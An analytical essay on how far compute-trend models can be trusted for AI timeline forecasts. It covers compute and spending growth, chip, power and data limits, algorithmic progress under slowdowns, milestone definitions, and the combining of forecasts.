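A timeline built on compute trends needs four estimates: how fast compute will grow, how fast algorithms will improve, how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces, and how much ability is needed to reach the goal. The historical record supports some of these estimates much better than others, so it makes more sense to judge each one separately than to trust or dismiss the whole timeline.

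Counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with yearly growth split into c from compute and a from better algorithms, the wait in years is

t = G / (c + a)

where G is the gap between the effective compute of today's best systems and the amount the goal requires. G depends both on the chosen goal and on how compute turns into ability.

### An illustrative case

If the gap is six orders of magnitude and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude), the rate Alexander used to check Cotra's forecast, closing the gap takes 5.8 years. The table shows the number of years for other gaps, and for growth that slows to 0.5 orders of magnitude a year after year three.

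| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Growth stays at 1.03 | Growth falls to 0.5 after year three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 12.8 |

At the steady rate, misjudging the gap by two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) moves the date by about two years. The slowdown delays the date by three years if the gap is six orders of magnitude and by five if it is eight. The two errors compound because each extra order of magnitude takes two years after the slowdown instead of one.

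Given how wrong each estimate could be, the compute requirement affects the forecast date most, followed by a lasting slowdown. A steady growth rate 20 percent lower would add only a year and a half. But Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, which she gave more than a third of her weight combined, are five orders of magnitude apart. Compute growth would take about five years to cover that gap at the steady rate and ten at the slower one.

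### Does compute grow like the trends that researchers have tested?

Measured in logarithms, higher spending supplied about three quarters of the growth in the training compute of leading language models, and cheaper computation supplied the other quarter. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that this compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 1.49-fold a year. Those two factors multiply to about 5.2, enough to account for the whole trend.

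The falling cost of computation resembles the cost curves that Farmer and Lafond tested, so the evidence for extending the trend several years is fairly good. But the record for AI chips is short, so the estimated slope could easily be wrong. Performance per dollar also rose unevenly, hardly changing until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Spending has no comparable record. AI companies have large revenues but are spending ahead of them, which puts them somewhere between chipmakers, who paid for progress out of sales, and fusion researchers, who depended on outside funding. A forecaster can therefore learn more by asking who will pay, and what they will be able to buy, than by extending the spending curve.

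### Money, chips, electricity and data

Money may run short first. In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, their infrastructure spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by about 23 percent, which would put spending above cash flow in the third quarter. The companies did not slow down as that point approached. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counted more than $210 billion of capital spending by four of the five in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

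The companies now have to borrow more. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects these five and the cloud company CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). They generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June. Moody's expects spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027, as chip shortages and limited electricity make data centres slower and more expensive to build.

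Financial analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to level off after 2027. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending is flat and chips keep improving at 49 percent a year, the computing power they add each year will grow about 1.5-fold annually. Epoch AI puts the current rate at 2.5-fold, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

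The analysts may be too cautious, as forecasters of solar power were for years. Their estimate of what the five largest companies will spend from 2026 to 2030 rose from $5.3 trillion in August to $5.8 trillion in early December, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). Customers also want more than the companies can supply, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that demand for AI output is apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

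The leading AI developers have partly escaped these limits by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the total and both kept quadrupling while the total tripled each year, they would have about 80 percent within five years. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach that share in three years. After that, quadrupling every year would require world spending on AI infrastructure to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, it expects a slowdown rather than a "wall", because chips would keep improving and companies could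 still train new models on the compute they had.

Chip production can't expand quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Even so, chip supply could keep up with the trend for a while. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that enough chips would exist by 2030 for a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times as large as GPT-4's. If training runs grew fivefold each year from GPT-4's release in 2023, they would be 78,000 times as large by 2030, which is within that range.

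Electricity is a tighter limit in the long run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide already draws about as much power as New York state. OpenAI's share rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Tripling every year until 2030 would bring it to about 460 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity use of the entire United States. OpenAI itself plans for slower growth. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, and reaching 12 would mean growing 2.5-fold a year.

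Two other sources of growth could end sooner. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Unless developers used more chips to compensate, fivefold annual growth in training compute would then fall to 3.6-fold. Text could also run short. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words, but the forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that newer "sparse" models, which use only part of their network for each word, need far more text than older estimates implied. A very large run in 2026 might need 400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion. Developers can loosen this limit by reusing text, which they can do about five times without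 much loss.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) uses some of these limits to make a dated forecast. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns on one expansion before funding the next, so longer projects slow growth. The article estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

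So far growth has sped up instead. The article put the growth of OpenAI's stock of compute at about 2.2-fold a year, based on its spending. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The forecast could still prove right, because most of the predicted delay falls after 2027, but anyone who used it to expect a slowdown in 2026 was too early.

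### What slower compute growth would do to algorithms

Forecasts of algorithmic progress have a much worse record than forecasts from cost curves. The main one old enough to check, Cotra's, was far too low, and even the current rate is very uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated it at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, that uncertainty alone means that closing a gap of six orders of magnitude in effective compute could take anywhere from 2.6 to 6.1 years.

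Their main question was what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a slowdown could hold back algorithms as well as the size of training runs. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A · C)

Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on E, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

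dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that companies divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

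They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. On those projections, AI would reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slowdown, as with the larger gap in the illustrative case.

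These delays depend on the assumption that experiments are the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent. AI researchers could change the result much more. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that there is a good chance AI could accelerate its own improvement without more hardware. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and is less confident in it than in its other work. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if AI did accelerate its own improvement in this way.

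Models differ on what happens if compute stops growing altogether. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon eventually stops growing too, whereas in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, companies with a fixed amount of compute keep advancing. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of ability. No actual slowdown has tested either model's assumptions.

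Some recent evidence counts against strict proportionality. The doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from about seven months to about four or less. Under strict proportionality, compute would have had to grow almost twice as fast in logarithmic terms, but Epoch AI's trend in training compute stayed at fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning may have raised the horizon without a matching rise in total compute. It is also possible that compute growth sped up unseen, because little public data exists on the compute behind the best closed models since early 2025.

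In the illustrative case, this disagreement changes the crossing time by nearly two years. The growth of 1.03 orders of magnitude per year consists of roughly 0.55 from compute and 0.48 from algorithms. If only compute growth halves after year three, crossing six orders of magnitude takes 6.9 years, compared with about 8.7 if algorithmic progress halves too.

### From compute to ability, and from ability to a goal

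Nobody has scored an old long-range forecast of what AI could do with a given amount of compute. The only evidence comes from short track records and experiments on existing models.

Whitfill and colleagues ran one such experiment, comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family uses nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute, a single slope explained 95 percent of the variation within the groups they compared.

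The line may bend, however. Progress levelled off somewhat at the top of the range, and allowing for this raised the predicted delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider the result decisive.

Small changes in the slope greatly change the result of a long extrapolation. If an AI system starts with a horizon of 16 hours and its effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude, the horizon reaches about four working years with a slope of 0.454, but only one with a slope of 0.35. That difference is larger than the one between Kokotajlo's old and new requirements for an Automated Coder.

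Changing the milestone being forecast can move the predicted date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by RAND in April, lists eight definitions of AGI in use. Some require AI to do most economically valuable work, others to match the best human professionals at nearly everything, and one to transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The review also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it changes society. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show large gains in productivity. So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

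Even with a fixed definition, it is hard to tell how close AI is to meeting it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80 percent of fields could be nearly there or very far off, depending on what the other 20 percent requires. A compute trend can't show which abilities are missing or whether more compute will supply them, so the forecaster has to judge both.

### Should trends get most of the weight?

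The case for giving trends most of the weight is that the alternatives have done worse, as in Mullins's collection and the hindcasts of solar costs. Experts have not done well on AI either. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 AI timeline predictions, which found expert forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

But success with cost curves supports only the parts of a timeline that resemble cost curves. It doesn't show whether the compute gap is four orders of magnitude or eight. Someone who gives the whole timeline the weight that its best-tested part deserves will be overconfident. Defenders of trends can reply that every rival method also needs a judgement about what human-level AI requires, and that this judgement usually goes unstated. That is a good reason to prefer the compute model to an unexplained guess, but not to trust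 its dates to within a year or two.

Other people give a trend little weight unless someone can explain why it will continue. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the kind of failure they have in mind. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams generalised the rate at which coal output doubled into a law of accelerating progress. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on people's views of technological history than on technical facts, and that those who call the transformation inevitable need to make a strong case.

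A recent example shows the same thing with better data. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI converts to growth of about 80-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would have taken its revenue past the output of the world economy. The figures were real, but growth had to slow, and a forecaster needed to know something about economies to see that.

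The best reply is that Farmer and Lafond got useful forecasts from cost records without explaining any of them. Causal explanations can also sound convincing and be wrong. Epoch AI's argument about lead times was detailed and plausible, but companies' spending on compute has since grown faster. Anyone who demands a causal explanation for why a trend will continue should therefore also demand one for why it will end. Growth in compute has at least a partial explanation, which is that companies buy chips because customers pay for better AI, and lenders expect those customers to keep paying. This explanation supports a few more years of fast growth, and it also shows why growth at the present rate can't last much longer than that without a much larger economy.

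### Combining several methods

Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review by Sarma and colleagues, who then checked and revised it. The review recommends combining several methods. It rates the robustness of compute trends and capital investment as high, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and specific dates as low. These ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date, but their order roughly matches the strength of the historical evidence for each part of a timeline.

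The review advises planners to prepare for several scenarios rather than average everyone's dates, and to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. These would include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research.

Combining forecasts improves accuracy only so far as their errors differ. If n forecasts each have a typical error of s years, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the typical error of their average is

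s · √((1 + (n − 1) · r) / n)

Averaging four forecasts that each have an error of four years reduces the error to two years if their errors are independent, but only to 3.5 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Surveys, prediction markets and compute models all show a recent shift towards earlier dates, so Sarma and colleagues rate the shift as a robust signal. But the people behind all three follow the same model releases and many of the same benchmarks, which makes the agreement weaker evidence than it looks. None of the studies that scored old long-range forecasts tested a combination of methods.

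A supporter of combining methods could answer that disagreement between them is more useful than agreement, because a forecaster can find out which assumption is responsible. An average would hide, for example, the contrast between Epoch AI's index and its test of office work, which is one of the most useful measurements of how test scores relate to real ability.

### Why doubt does not by itself favour late dates

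Distrust of compute models alone is not a reason to expect human-level AI later than they predict, though people who distrust them often do. If the gap could be two orders of magnitude larger than the forecaster thinks, it could also be two orders smaller, and growth could be faster or slower than expected.

Suppose the median forecast is 5.8 years and the typical error is a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 5 percent chance of arrival within three years and a 4 percent chance of a wait longer than twelve. A forecaster who then decides the model is less reliable might raise the typical error to a factor of 2.5. This increases the chance of arrival within three years to 24 percent and the chance of a wait longer than twelve to 21 percent. The median stays the same, but the average wait gets longer, because arrival could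 come decades after the median but at most 5.8 years before it.

Specific doubts do move a forecast earlier or later. Evidence that lenders are about to stop funding data centres favours later dates, and evidence that AI is speeding up its own development favours earlier ones. Someone who gives a model less weight must also give more weight to something else, and the new forecast depends on what that is. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo both had doubts about the AI Futures Model, but Lifland's doubts favoured a later date and Kokotajlo's an earlier one.

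Many of the events in old forecast collections never happened, which is a modest reason to favor later dates. But recent AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, and forecasters have revised them in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that some prominent forecasters moved to later dates in late 2025, and the AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again.
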